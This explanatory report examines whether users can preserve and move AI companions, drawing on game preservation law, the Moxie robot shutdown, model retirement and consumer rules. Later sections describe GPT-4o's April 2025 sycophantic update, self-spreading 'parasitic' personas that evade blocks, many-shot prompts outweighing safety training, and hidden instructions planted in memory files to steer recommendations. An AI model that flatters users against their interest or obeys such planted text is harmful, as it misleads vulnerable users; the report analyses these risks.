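Rewriting produces a new program that does the old one's job. Players often do this for online games by recording the messages between the game and the company's server, working out what each one means, and writing a replacement server. They tend to call the result a "server emulator", but it is new code, usually written without seeing the original server's code.

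The last practice is to keep the service running, which people outside the original company can also do. NCSoft closed its online game *City of Heroes* in 2012. Fans later ran it on private servers, and in January 2024 NCSoft gave one group a licence to do so officially.

| Practice | What it could save of Milo | What would be missing | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archiving | Chat history, notes, description and portrait, and the weights if the developer stores them | Any new reply | Nobody, for files Ana already has, but the developer for the weights |
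| Emulation | The look of the old app | Replies, which came from a server | Whoever holds the app's files |
| Rewriting | A likeness of Milo on another model | Habits of the old model that no file records | A new provider, or a user with the skills |
| Continued running | Milo with the same model, prompt and filters | Nothing, unless the operator changes something | The provider, or someone it licenses |

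Emulation would work very well for a language model if people had the weights. A model's replies come from a long series of multiplications and additions, which any large enough computer can do. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which may change an occasional word, but the randomness in a model's replies usually matters more. People can't run GPT-4o because OpenAI hasn't released the weights, not because it needs old hardware.

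### Copy protection in the United States

Some old software won't start without its original disc or a reply from a server that no longer exists. In the United States, bypassing such a check can be illegal even for someone who owns the copy. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. This rule is separate from the ban on unauthorised copying, so a library might be entitled to make a preservation copy and still break the law if it bypasses the check to do so.

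Congress also created a procedure for exceptions. Every three years the US Copyright Office takes petitions, hears both sides and advises the Librarian of Congress, who adopts temporary exemptions. Petitioners have to show that the rule is hindering, or probably will hinder, lawful uses of a particular class of works. An exemption lets someone break a lock but doesn't let anyone distribute tools for breaking it, so an archive may need its own technical staff.

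Since 2015, people who own a game that must check in with a discontinued server have been allowed to bypass the check and keep playing on their own machines. Libraries, archives and museums can do the same to keep such games playable. In 2018 the Librarian of Congress extended the institutions' exemption to games that run partly on a server, if the institution has lawfully obtained the server's code. A museum that owns only the disc can't use this exemption to reconstruct the missing server. The 2018 rules also let institutions preserve other software that is no longer reasonably available to buy.

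At first, institutions could make the preserved works available only on their own premises. In 2021, the Librarian allowed remote access to software other than games, but limited how many people could use it at once and for how long. Two library groups asked for remote access to games as well, but the Librarian refused in October 2024. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

Archivists argue that the limit keeps most of video game history out of reach. The Video Game History Foundation, a US non-profit, found in 2023 that 87% of classic games released in the country were out of print. To study one, a researcher may have to buy an old console and a second-hand copy, or travel to a collection that has them.

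Publishers replied that remote access would create a free online arcade and compete with their own re-releases. A lawyer for their trade group, the Entertainment Software Association (ESA), told the Copyright Office that its members would not support remote access under any conditions. The Office concluded that the libraries' proposal did too little to stop people from playing for fun, and that this could harm the market for older games. The foundation's figure weakens the argument about harm, because most old games currently earn their publishers nothing, though nobody can be sure which ones a publisher will want to sell again.

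Neither side was thinking of companions, and the exemptions would do little for Ana. They cover institutions that already have a copy, and no library has GPT-4o. No exemption permits breaking into OpenAI's servers to take the weights. If OpenAI donated the model to a library on the terms that apply to games, Ana could perhaps load Milo's description at a terminal in the reading room, but she couldn't talk to him from home after a late shift. Those terms would suit a historian studying how people talked to AI in 2025. Ana wants something much closer to private enjoyment at home, which the Copyright Office has resisted allowing.

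### The campaign to keep online games playable

Players who want to keep using games they bought have taken their case to legislators. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) traces the campaign to 2024, when Ubisoft shut down the racing game *The Crew* and it stopped working for everyone who had bought it. The French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir took the matter to court in March 2026.

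The campaigners also used a European citizens' initiative, a formal request for the European Commission to propose a law. A valid initiative needs a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least a quarter of the member states. The European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) reports 1,294,188 verified signatures, with the minimum reached in 24 states.

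The initiative's organisers are asking for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when support ends. They do not ask for ownership of the games or expect publishers to keep paying for them afterwards. At meetings in 2026 they added that they meant only games not yet developed. A studio could therefore plan for the end of support while designing a game, for instance by making it able to switch to an offline mode.

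The European Commission refused on 16 June 2026. Its *On the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026) concludes that such a duty "would not be proportionate". The Commission argues that copyright holders may decide how long to license their work, and that handing over server software could expose trade secrets. It also cites the cost of engineering and licence renewals, in an industry where 26% of European developers had lost their jobs within a year. Players on unsupported servers could face security risks, and a badly moderated server could damage the publisher's reputation.

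Some of these objections are much weaker for certain games. Consumer groups told the Commission that some single-player games contact the company only to check that the player has a valid copy, and could easily work without that check. In October 2025, Ubisoft added an offline mode to *The Crew 2*, the sequel to the game that started the campaign. A game in which thousands of people share one world uses its server for far more, and making it work without one could mean rebuilding much of it.

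The Commission also said that existing law protects players' money, and the same protection applies to other digital services. Under Directive 2019/770, ending a service sooner than a consumer could reasonably expect can count as a failure to supply what the contract promised. The consumer can then terminate the contract and recover part of any advance payment. If Ana paid €120 for a year of a companion app and it closed after nine months, she could claim €30, plus any unspent virtual currency. The refund for a "lifetime" subscription is harder to calculate, because it depends on how long she could reasonably have expected the service to last and on how the company advertised it. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on this reading of the directive.

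A company that has decided to close a service must also tell existing customers, because the news could affect whether they spend more on it. A contract term that lets the company end the service without a clear reason or reasonable notice may be unfair, and an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. These rules might have given Soulmate's users more than a week's notice. But as consumer groups told the Commission, players mainly want to keep their games, not receive compensation, and €30 would be an even poorer substitute for a companion than for a game.

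The Commission promised to start talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct for closing games, rather than propose a law. It also promised a report on how the directive applies when companies discontinue digital services, which could also matter to companion users.

The campaign then turned to the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 11 November. According to Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026), preservation is not among the headline measures, and campaigners intend to ask members of the European Parliament to add it.

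California came closer to passing a law. Rodriguez-Amat explains that its Protect Our Games Act would have required publishers to keep a game working normally for three years after its last sale. When closing a game, they would have had to give players a way to continue, such as an offline mode or community servers, unless security or legal reasons made this impossible. The ESA objected that developers could end up "keeping old systems running instead of creating new games", according to a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *The Stop Killing Games movement hits another major milestone*.

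LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) records that the state assembly passed the bill by 43 votes to 16. It then failed in a senate committee on 29 June, with four votes for, three against and four abstentions, because a bill needs a majority of the whole committee. The committee may still reconsider it, and Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* reports that the campaign is looking at a federal bill.

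### What games and companions have in common

Games are a useful comparison because the essential part of both games and companion apps has moved onto the company's computers. A game from the late 1990s usually ran on the player's own machine, and friends could connect directly or run a server themselves. Many modern games need a company's server to match players, store their progress or run the shared world. A companion app depends on the company's servers even more, because a remote model writes every reply and Milo has no offline mode.

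Both products may also contain parts that the seller doesn't own. A racing game may license its cars for five years, and a small companion app may rent its model by the month. The app's seller couldn't comply with a law requiring it to leave Milo working unless the law also bound the model's developer.

Users can't rebuild a companion the way players can rebuild a game server. A game server mostly follows fixed rules, which patient players can infer from recorded messages. If a car loses a tenth of its speed on gravel, a replacement server can apply the same rule. GPT-4o's manner comes from an enormous number of weights, which users can't work out from any number of saved chats. Ana could train another model on Milo's 20,000 replies and get something that sounds like him, but if she raised a subject they had never discussed, she would have no rule to check its reply against.

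Players also want the same game, so one working replacement can serve all of them, whereas Milo's memories concern one person. Users would share a preserved GPT-4o, but each would still have to supply their own private records.

### Moxie and OpenMoxie

Moxie was a small robot with an animated face. The Californian company Embodied sold it for about $800 as a companion for children aged five to ten. In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was closing after an investor withdrew. Moxie relied on language models and other software running online to converse, so the robots would soon stop talking. The company gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children.

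Cagiltay and colleagues studied the shutdown and found, according to a summary by Do and colleagues, that it placed heavy emotional and technical burdens on families. Parents of an upset child also had to decide whether to attempt a repair. Cagiltay and colleagues argue that companies should plan for the end of such a product, with clear communication, some form of emotional closure and a way to preserve continuity. Emotional closure and continuity can conflict, since a child who has said goodbye to a robot may find it talking again a month later.

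Some former members of Embodied's technical team built OpenMoxie, a replacement for the company's servers, and published its code. A parent installs it on a home computer, and the robot connects to that computer instead of to Embodied. This works only because Embodied, before closing its servers, sent the robots an update that let them connect elsewhere. A Moxie that stayed switched off until the servers closed could miss the update and keep trying to connect to a server that no longer existed.

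OpenMoxie restored conversation and some of the robot's activities. The face, voice and movements had survived in the robot. But OpenMoxie didn't include Embodied's full online service, and families couldn't count on getting back what that service had stored about their child. In terms of the earlier comparison between sameness and likeness, the restored robot had its old body, a new model and a partial memory. A child might care most about the body, which Milo doesn't have.

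The replacement also needed a computer that stayed on, an adult who could install the software, and a paid OpenAI account for the language model. If OpenAI retired that model, the parent would have to choose another, and Moxie's manner might change again. Any checks that Embodied had run on its servers were gone too, so the parent became responsible for what the robot said to the child.

An older robot, Sony's original Aibo dog, was easier to save because its software ran inside the dog. After Sony stopped repairing it in 2014, a company founded by former Sony engineers kept many of the dogs working with parts from broken ones. A manufacturer that wants its companion robot to outlive the company can help customers most by designing it, before the first one is sold, to work without the company's servers. This is becoming more practical as small models improve, though a model that fits in a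 toy would probably be worse at conversation than one in a data centre.

### Retired AI models

Storing a model costs far less than keeping it in service. As a rough example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing it costs $40 a month. To answer messages, the operator has to load the weights into the memory of at least 25 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $36,500 a month, before staff costs and the extra memory that conversations require.

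Split among 1,000 subscribers, that would be $36.50 each a month, which some people attached to GPT-4o might be willing to pay. It would not be sensible for one user to run such a model alone. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so its real costs may be quite different, but serving the model would still cost far more than storing it.

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models therefore costs it little, and it does not entitle anyone to use them. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the stated preferences included more support for users who valued a particular model, and Anthropic published guidance for such users. It has also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users, and to developers on request, but has made no general commitment to do the same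 for other models.

OpenAI has not publicly promised to keep GPT-4o's weights, which the coalition asked it to do in July 2026. The company may well be keeping them anyway, given the low cost, but users have no way to check. Ana can't use the model whether it is archived or deleted, though OpenAI could later decide to bring back an archived model.

Releasing the weights would let other people run the model, though seldom on their own computers. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, a model it had already replaced. The files take up about 500 gigabytes, and according to xAI, running the model requires eight chips with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Most of GPT-4o's former users would likewise need a company to host the model, but they could choose which one, and no single company could take the model away from all of them.

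Businesses can also use software escrow to protect programs they depend on. The maker deposits its code with a third party, who gives it to the customer if the maker goes bankrupt or stops support. A companion app could deposit its prompts, memory software and any adapters in the same way, and a successor could use them to reopen the service. Escrow would have suited Soulmate or Moxie better than GPT-4o, whose developer is still in business and chose to retire it. An app that rents its model could not deposit the model itself, which generates the replies.

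### How far the precedents go

The work of libraries and archives, and Anthropic's practice of storing model weights, support the idea that a company shouldn't destroy the record of something people cared about. Ana has a stronger claim to her transcript than a library has to a game, because she wrote half of the transcript and it describes her life. The publishers' main objection doesn't apply to her transcript, since it doesn't compete with anything OpenAI sells.

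Most precedents for keeping a product running are voluntary. NCSoft licensed a fan-run server, Ubisoft added an offline mode, and Embodied let its robots connect to another server. These cases show that a company can let a product outlast its support, at least when the technical work is manageable, but not that the law should require it. The Commission and a California senate committee both declined to take that step for games. A developer facing a demand to keep GPT-4o available could point to those refusals and add that a large model costs far more to run than most old games.

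It could also point to a difference in safety, which matters more than cost. A preserved game from 1995 does roughly what it did in 1995, and a player who dislikes it can stop. A preserved companion keeps producing new replies, and it might be talking to someone who is suicidal years after anyone last checked how it handles such conversations. The security risk that the Commission saw in unsupported games comes mostly from outside attackers, but an old companion could harm its user while working as its developer built it.

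The choice of which version to preserve can also affect that risk. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times, and in April 2025 it released an excessively flattering version that it withdrew within days. An archivist would want that version because it is an important part of the model's history, but a user who asked for "the original GPT-4o" might get it by accident, or might prefer it. A library can keep a dangerous chemistry book on the shelf because the book, unlike a running companion, doesn't adapt its advice to the reader.

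## Whether a moved persona escapes safety updates

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it controlled every copy. It has no such control over a persona that a user has moved to another company or a home computer. A right to portability might therefore let people move a companion and miss a later change meant to protect them. How much protection they would lose depends on where in the system the provider had put it.

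### Where the safeguards are

Suppose Ana writes to Milo late one night that she can't see the point of going on. In ChatGPT, the model's training makes a caring reply more likely, and the hidden system prompt may add instructions for such moments. Other software may pass her message to a more cautious model, check the reply before she sees it, or show her a crisis line number. If OpenAI believes she is under 18, stricter rules apply to the whole conversation. Her export would contain their conversation but none of these safeguards.

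| Safeguard | Does it leave with the persona files? | At a strict new provider | At a lax new provider | On the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the weights | No | A model trained to handle distress | Perhaps a model chosen because it refuses little | Whatever training the downloaded model has had |
| Filters | No | The provider's own | Few or none | None, unless the user installs one |
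| Hidden system prompt | No | The provider's own safety instructions | Perhaps instructions to keep the user talking | Only what the user writes |
| Routing of sensitive chats | No | A more cautious model takes over | None | None: one model usually answers everything |
| Crisis referral | No | Detection of danger and details of local help | A general notice | None |
| Age check | No: it belongs to the account | An estimate of age or an identity check | A box to tick | None |

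The transferred files can provide a little protection. Ana's instruction against flattery moves with Milo's description, and a transcript in which the old model handled a bad night well gives the new model a good example. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, a persona's text made one model more likely to follow rules.

A stricter provider may also protect users more than their old one did. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and applies it to every user it detects as under 18. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), this version uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. If a teenager moved a boyfriend persona there, it would no longer act like a boyfriend.

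California and New York require suicide protocols, which set a minimum for some lax providers. But when someone runs a model at home, there is no operator to carry out the protocol.

### Three ways to lose an update

The simplest way for a persona to escape safety updates is to move to a service with weaker safeguards. Milo's files may be harmless, but the new company might have no crisis referral and no routing. This risk exists without portability, because anyone can start a new companion on a lax app, but being able to bring Milo gives Ana a stronger reason to switch.

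Imported text can also bring back behaviour that an update removed. If Milo used to praise every impulsive plan, and Ana loads a hundred of those replies as samples of his style, the new model may copy the praise along with the humour. This could happen even at a careful provider, because the model would be imitating the samples.

Finally, the old model may keep running without the update. This is the only one of the three mechanisms that involves the old weights, and it is the hardest to correct. A provider can improve its filters and a user can edit a file, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator, Roetzer, who said of the GPT-4o rollback that with an open-source model, "you can't roll these things back".

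A right to download, transfer or import a persona raises only the risks from weaker safeguards and imported text. The third risk comes with the demand for access to the original model, and how large it is depends on the form of access. If OpenAI itself kept running GPT-4o, it could still change the prompt, add filters or switch the model off.

Other companies' apps can still rent two versions of GPT-4o from OpenAI. Both date from 2024, so they don't include the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, but they also lack later improvements. ChatGPT's own prompt and routing don't apply in these apps, so their makers have to provide their own. OpenAI can still switch these versions off.

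### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tended to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible risk to mental health.

The cause was partly reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, software scores them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company thinks this score, along with changes to memory and other features, weakened the effect of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

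The tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began replacing the model with an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and more guardrails. These fixes were in the prompt, the weights and the surrounding software, none of which would be in a user's export.

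Ana's export would still contain what Milo wrote during those days. If he wrote at a steady pace, he produced about 18 replies a day, so about 73 of his 20,000 replies, or less than 0.4%, would have come from the flattering model. A new model that drew on the archive at random would rarely use them.

A companion service, however, searches old messages by subject rather than at random. Suppose Ana had spent that weekend discussing whether to quit her job without another one lined up, and Milo had called it the bravest idea she'd ever had. When she mentions quitting again, the new service may find those replies and give them to the model. Ana might also choose them as samples of Milo's voice because they were so warm.

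The lawsuits against OpenAI cover more than those few days. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August over his conversations with GPT-4o. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, but it had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI began routing some sensitive conversations to other models. This protection is separate from GPT-4o, so if OpenAI released the weights, people would get the model named in the lawsuits without the routing.

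### Teenagers on Character.AI

Character.AI's restriction on teenagers changed who could use the service. After several lawsuits, the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the exclusion has applied since 25 November.

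Outside pressure continued in December 2025, when 42 attorneys general asked 13 companies for better safeguards for children and vulnerable people, according to MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025). Kentucky then sued Character.AI in the first state action against an AI chatbot, which Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes as a possible model for other states. Character.AI also settled several suits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide in 2026, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

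Suppose a 16-year-old named Leo wrote a character on Character.AI and talked to it every evening, and the company then determined that he is a minor. That finding is attached to his account, not to the character, so he can paste the same description into an app that asks only for a date of birth, give a false one, and carry on. This would work even at a well-run app if it had no way of knowing his age.

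Refusing Leo an export would do little to stop him, because he wrote the description and can retype it. It would mainly deprive him of his chat history, which may include conversations he wants to keep or show to a parent or therapist. An age check at the new service would protect him more, whether or not he brought a file.

Age checks also misclassify some adults as minors, and portability can help those adults by letting them take their companions elsewhere. Character.AI estimates age from users' interactions and other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the company has more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Wrongly classing 2% of the remaining 18.9 million accounts as belonging to minors would shut out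 378,000.

Character.AI's bankruptcy has raised the question of whether safeguards should follow a companion to a new owner. The attorneys general who objected to the sale argued that the platform can't be sold without the safeguards that consumer and companion-chatbot laws require, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. They had separately asked for nine conditions on user data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract.

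The buyer has since committed to keeping the platform's safety and privacy standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. A court can attach conditions to a sale like this because one company takes over the whole service. When users move one at a time to dozens of apps, no court oversees the moves, so any conditions would have to come from a general law.

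### Persona texts that users pass around

Some people already move personas between models without any legal right or official tool. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" an AI persona, usually in ChatGPT. Many of these personas talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and encouraged users to spread the word.

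Lopez distinguishes two kinds of text that these users share. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to produce a persona of this general type. A "spore" is a fuller collection of information about a particular persona that lets it reappear in a new chat or on another model. Spores are much like the package Ana would assemble for Milo, and most users make them for themselves. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as writing spores or spreading seeds.

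Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found that about half produced a persona of the expected type. This suggests that text alone can recreate some of a persona's behavior on a newer model from the same company. But Lopez tested informally, judged the results by feel, and didn't measure whether the new personas gave dangerous advice.

It is hard to tell how much harm these personas do. Lopez found effects ranging from preventing suicide to causing it, and thinks most cases were harmful because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs. But Lopez was looking for striking cases on public forums, where people with a quiet, harmless companion have little reason to post. One commenter objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that many users may think they are helping a sentient being in trouble. Lopez replied that good intentions don't make the effect on the user less harmful.

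*Persona Parasitology*, a response to Lopez, treats the text as what spreads and the persona as its symptom. If people keep copying personas between models, traits that help a persona survive each move, such as a wish for continuity or a habit of asking users to share the text, should become more common. If companies try to block these personas, the versions that escape notice should spread instead. The essay also predicts that personas in long private relationships will tend to do less harm than those that get users to post online, because a private persona lasts only as long as its user keeps coming back.

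These predictions rest on an analogy with biological parasites, which may be a poor guide. If the predictions are right, Milo is a lower risk than a persona with a manifesto. An import button on every service could help the more contagious texts spread, but copying and pasting a page of text is already easy. Even if the large companies suppress harmful personas, Lopez expects the personas to survive on models whose weights are public.

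### How old text affects a new model

A long history can change a model's behaviour even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. OpenAI said that memory had worsened the April 2025 problem in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Shomik Jain and colleagues tested the question more directly in work presented in 2026, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people as context for five models. Four of the five became more likely to agree with the user, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect.

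This matters for portability because memory imports usually transfer a condensed profile. The 80 notes might do the most to make the new model agree with Ana, even though they would preserve the least of Milo's voice. But a model that agrees more often doesn't necessarily give dangerous advice, and the researchers didn't study companions moved from another service.

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2024 that a long prompt full of examples of bad conduct can outweigh a model's safety training, and that the effect grows with the number of examples. An ordinary companion's history is nothing like those prompts, but one in which the companion had repeatedly encouraged a user to starve herself would be closer. The user who exported that history might be the person most at risk.

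Imported text can also contain instructions the user never meant to bring. A model receives everything as text, so it can't always distinguish facts about the user from instructions to follow. If someone hides an instruction in a memory file, the service may send it to the model with every later message. Suppose Ana downloads an improved character card for Milo from a forum. One entry, which loads only when she mentions money, might contain an instruction to recommend a particular lender. She might never open that entry, and the recommendation would come from a companion she trusts.

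Companies have already tried a milder version of this. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had placed hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These attempts show that businesses see value in getting into an assistant's memory, but not how often they succeed. A planted note could then move with the user to a new provider, because users usually import memories by asking the old assistant to list everything it remembers.

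Hidden instructions may also target the person. Lopez found a user and persona sharing a seed with explicit instructions for replacing the reader's view of reality. Software that looks for attempts to steal passwords or send data elsewhere would probably miss this, because the text works by persuading someone over many conversations.

### Moving to a safer provider

A user may also want to leave a provider because it is unsafe. In Tech and Social Cohesion, Lena Slachmuijlder, who works on digital peacebuilding, argues that "the freedom to leave is a safety feature". She points to new rankings of how well AI systems protect children and users' well-being. Such rankings help people less if switching means losing everything their current chatbot knows about them.

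The April 2025 update supports her argument. For a few days, the newest version of GPT-4o was more dangerous than the one it replaced, and its maker had released it partly because users liked it. Someone who had moved a companion to another provider on the Friday would have been better off for avoiding the update. A rule that always favoured the current provider's latest version would have led to the wrong choice in this case.

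Slachmuijlder also warns that "a move is only as safe as where it lands". Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly risk of serious harm is 1% at the old provider, 0.5% at a safer one and 3% at a laxer one. Four people would then have to move to the safer provider to offset each person who moved to the laxer one, so the destination matters more than the number of people who move. People who leave because of a restriction are likely to look for a service without it, while people who leave because of a bad ranking are likely to look for a better one.

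A provider can describe a commercial decision as a safety measure. Do and colleagues classified half of the disruptions they studied as driven by safety or regulation, relying on reasons companies gave or news reports repeated. That category includes the case of Janitor AI, a role-play service that lost access to a model because of an outside supplier's terms of use. A company might say it has blocked exports to protect vulnerable users when its main concern is losing subscribers.

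One test of such a claim is whether the provider has stopped using the component itself. If OpenAI refused to let Ana load the flattering replies of April 2025 into another service, it could point out that it had withdrawn the model that wrote them. A provider that still sold a romantic persona to new subscribers would have little basis for calling the same persona too dangerous to export.

### Partial remedies and their privacy costs

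When a user imports a persona, the new provider could check the file for hidden instructions and examples of harmful conduct before its model uses it. The provider would have to examine the whole archive, including conversations that Ana might have preferred to leave out. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of her 40,000 messages, any staff who reviewed those 400 would probably read some of her most intimate ones.

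Screening on the user's own device would avoid much of this problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's Selective Memory already scans exports locally for sensitive subjects, though it doesn't look for attacks. Local screening would work well against hidden instructions, which Ana wants to find, but much less well against behavior she wants the persona to keep, because she could ignore the result.

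A persona export could include a signed statement that the user is over 18, without a name or date of birth. The new provider would learn little else about the user, but if the statement carried the same identifier at every service, companies could link the person's accounts. A statement that Leo is under 18 would protect him only if services required an age statement from everyone, since he could otherwise leave it out.

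Koh (2026) argues in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* that age checks should be compulsory. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, considers age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media regulation and instead prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

Risk flags reveal much more. A note that Ana once seemed suicidal might help a new provider respond sooner, but it could also stay on her record for years after she had recovered, or be wrong from the start. According to Hong, the proposed sale of Character.AI's data included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, so such records can end up with a buyer the user never chose. People who expected this might stop telling a companion when they were in danger. It would be safer to let Ana decide whether to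 pass on a warning, and to require the new provider to respond to what she says on its service.

**Excluding recalled components.** A provider could publish a list of withdrawn models, prompts and adapters, with the dates they were in use. Ana's new service could then keep Milo's 73 replies in her archive but leave them out of the text it gives the model. The privacy risk is low because the service needs only the date and model name of each message, though a full set of timestamps also shows when she was awake and how much she relied on Milo.

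This depends on the old provider being open about its mistakes. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance and had given too little detail about the changes in its release notes. Another company would have struggled to identify the affected replies until OpenAI explained what had happened. The list also would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

**Recording origin.** Each part of a persona could carry a label saying who wrote it, which model produced it and whether anyone had changed it since. If a popular persona turned out to contain a hidden instruction, services could use the labels to find and remove copies. Retyping the text would remove the label, so labels would help honest users more than they hindered attackers. They could also connect a sexual or political persona to the person who created it. Slachmuijlder warns that in a conflict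 zone, an archive on someone's phone could become a liability at a checkpoint, and a record of authorship would increase that risk. A random identifier would reveal less than a name, as long as nobody published the list matching identifiers to names.

None of these measures would make a lax provider add a crisis protocol. DTI has tested a trust registry that vets companies before they receive direct transfers. It checks whether they store data securely, whether they might abuse it, and whether their consent forms match what they do with it. A version for companions could also check how a service responds to a suicidal user and whether it has a way to keep children out. This would require information about companies, not users, so it would have little effect on users' privacy. But Ana could still download her files and upload them to a service that had failed the check or never applied.

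## The argument for a right, premise by premise

Letting people move a companion weakens safeguards and has other drawbacks. Supporters of a right to do so have to show that its benefits outweigh these drawbacks and that nothing simpler would work as well. Their case has five premises.

1. Users have a weighty interest in keeping the relationship.
2. The provider's control leaves that interest exposed.
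3. Moving the persona to another provider would protect it.
4. The cost to others is acceptable.
5. A right does this better than market offers or a duty to close services with care.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is more fragile than it looks. Someone who was 80% sure of each premise, and treated them as independent, would be only about 33% sure that all five are true. But a premise that is false as stated can still be true in a weaker form, and then it supports a weaker right.

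### An interest in keeping the relationship

People often grieve when they lose an AI companion, but their grief shows only that they were attached to it. A gambler may also grieve when a casino closes, and few people think this gives him a claim to keep it open. The first premise therefore needs a reason why attachment to a companion deserves protection.

One reason is that the user helped write the shared history. Ana wrote half of the 40,000 messages, and Milo wrote the other half in reply. Copyright law may give her no claim to his replies, but people keep old letters for reasons other than copyright. In 2024 DTI described a chatbot's output as arguably a "co-creation" with the user.

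The companion may also give the user something that nothing else does. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies on RedNote, a Chinese social platform, from the months around the July 2026 withdrawals. Some users argued that people turn to AI because they can't get emotional support elsewhere, so removing it leaves them with even less. The study didn't measure how common this view was.

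Critics can answer that a dependent user's wish to keep a companion is part of the problem, as Chen came to think her own wish was. Yet refusing an export still lets people have companions but ties them to one company, which can go on selling them the same conversations. A government that considers those conversations harmful should restrict them whichever company provides them.

The objection is stronger when a service closes, because some users who couldn't take the companion with them would give it up. Even then, it applies only to continuing the relationship, and someone who has decided to stop may still want to keep their messages.

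### Exposure to one company's decisions

A provider can change a companion, withdraw it or charge more for it, and a user with a long history has a reason to put up with a lot before leaving. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving becomes psychologically difficult once a system holds someone's intimate disclosures and coping routines. It predicts that leading companies will gain market share as a result, and that strong portability rights would weaken the effect. It leaves these propositions for others to test.

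A provider can charge more if users would lose their companion by leaving. Suppose Milo is worth $50 a month to Ana, and a new companion elsewhere would be worth $20. Her provider can charge up to $30 a month more than a rival before she would do better to leave. If moving Milo preserved 70% of that $30 difference, the rival's version would be worth $41 to her, and the limit would fall to $9. The provider could also take advantage of her reluctance to leave by showing her advertisements or running a cheaper model.

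Riley (2025), in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, saw no significant lock-in preventing people from switching between AI services at the time. This is a notable concession, because Riley runs DTI and wants more portability. But Riley expects lock-in to become a danger as personalisation becomes a larger part of these services and investors want returns. The essay is also about AI users in general, and people with a companion have more to lose by switching than people who use a chatbot to edit text.

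Moving exposes the user to another company's decisions, which is a harder problem for this premise. One RedNote user worried that the new service might also remove characters or change its models. Others built their own interface around a rented model, but the supplier could still cut off access. Running a model at home gave users more control, if they had the equipment and the skills. When someone recommended this, another user replied that they didn't have a computer. Portability therefore lets users leave one provider for another, but it doesn't end their dependence on providers.

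### What a move protects

Users in Yuan and colleagues' study had mixed results when they moved their companions. One could still talk naturally with the companion, which could still draw on details from earlier conversations. Another rebuilt the character, the model and the shared memories, and felt that the companion had returned. But one moved companion referred to events that had never happened, and a user described the change in another companion's manner as losing a lover for a second time. We can't tell from the study how often moves succeed.

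This uncertainty makes it risky to promise continuity. The title of an Engadget guide, *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026), promises far more than Anthropic does. A student moving project notes may lose little by believing the title, but someone moving a companion could lose much more.

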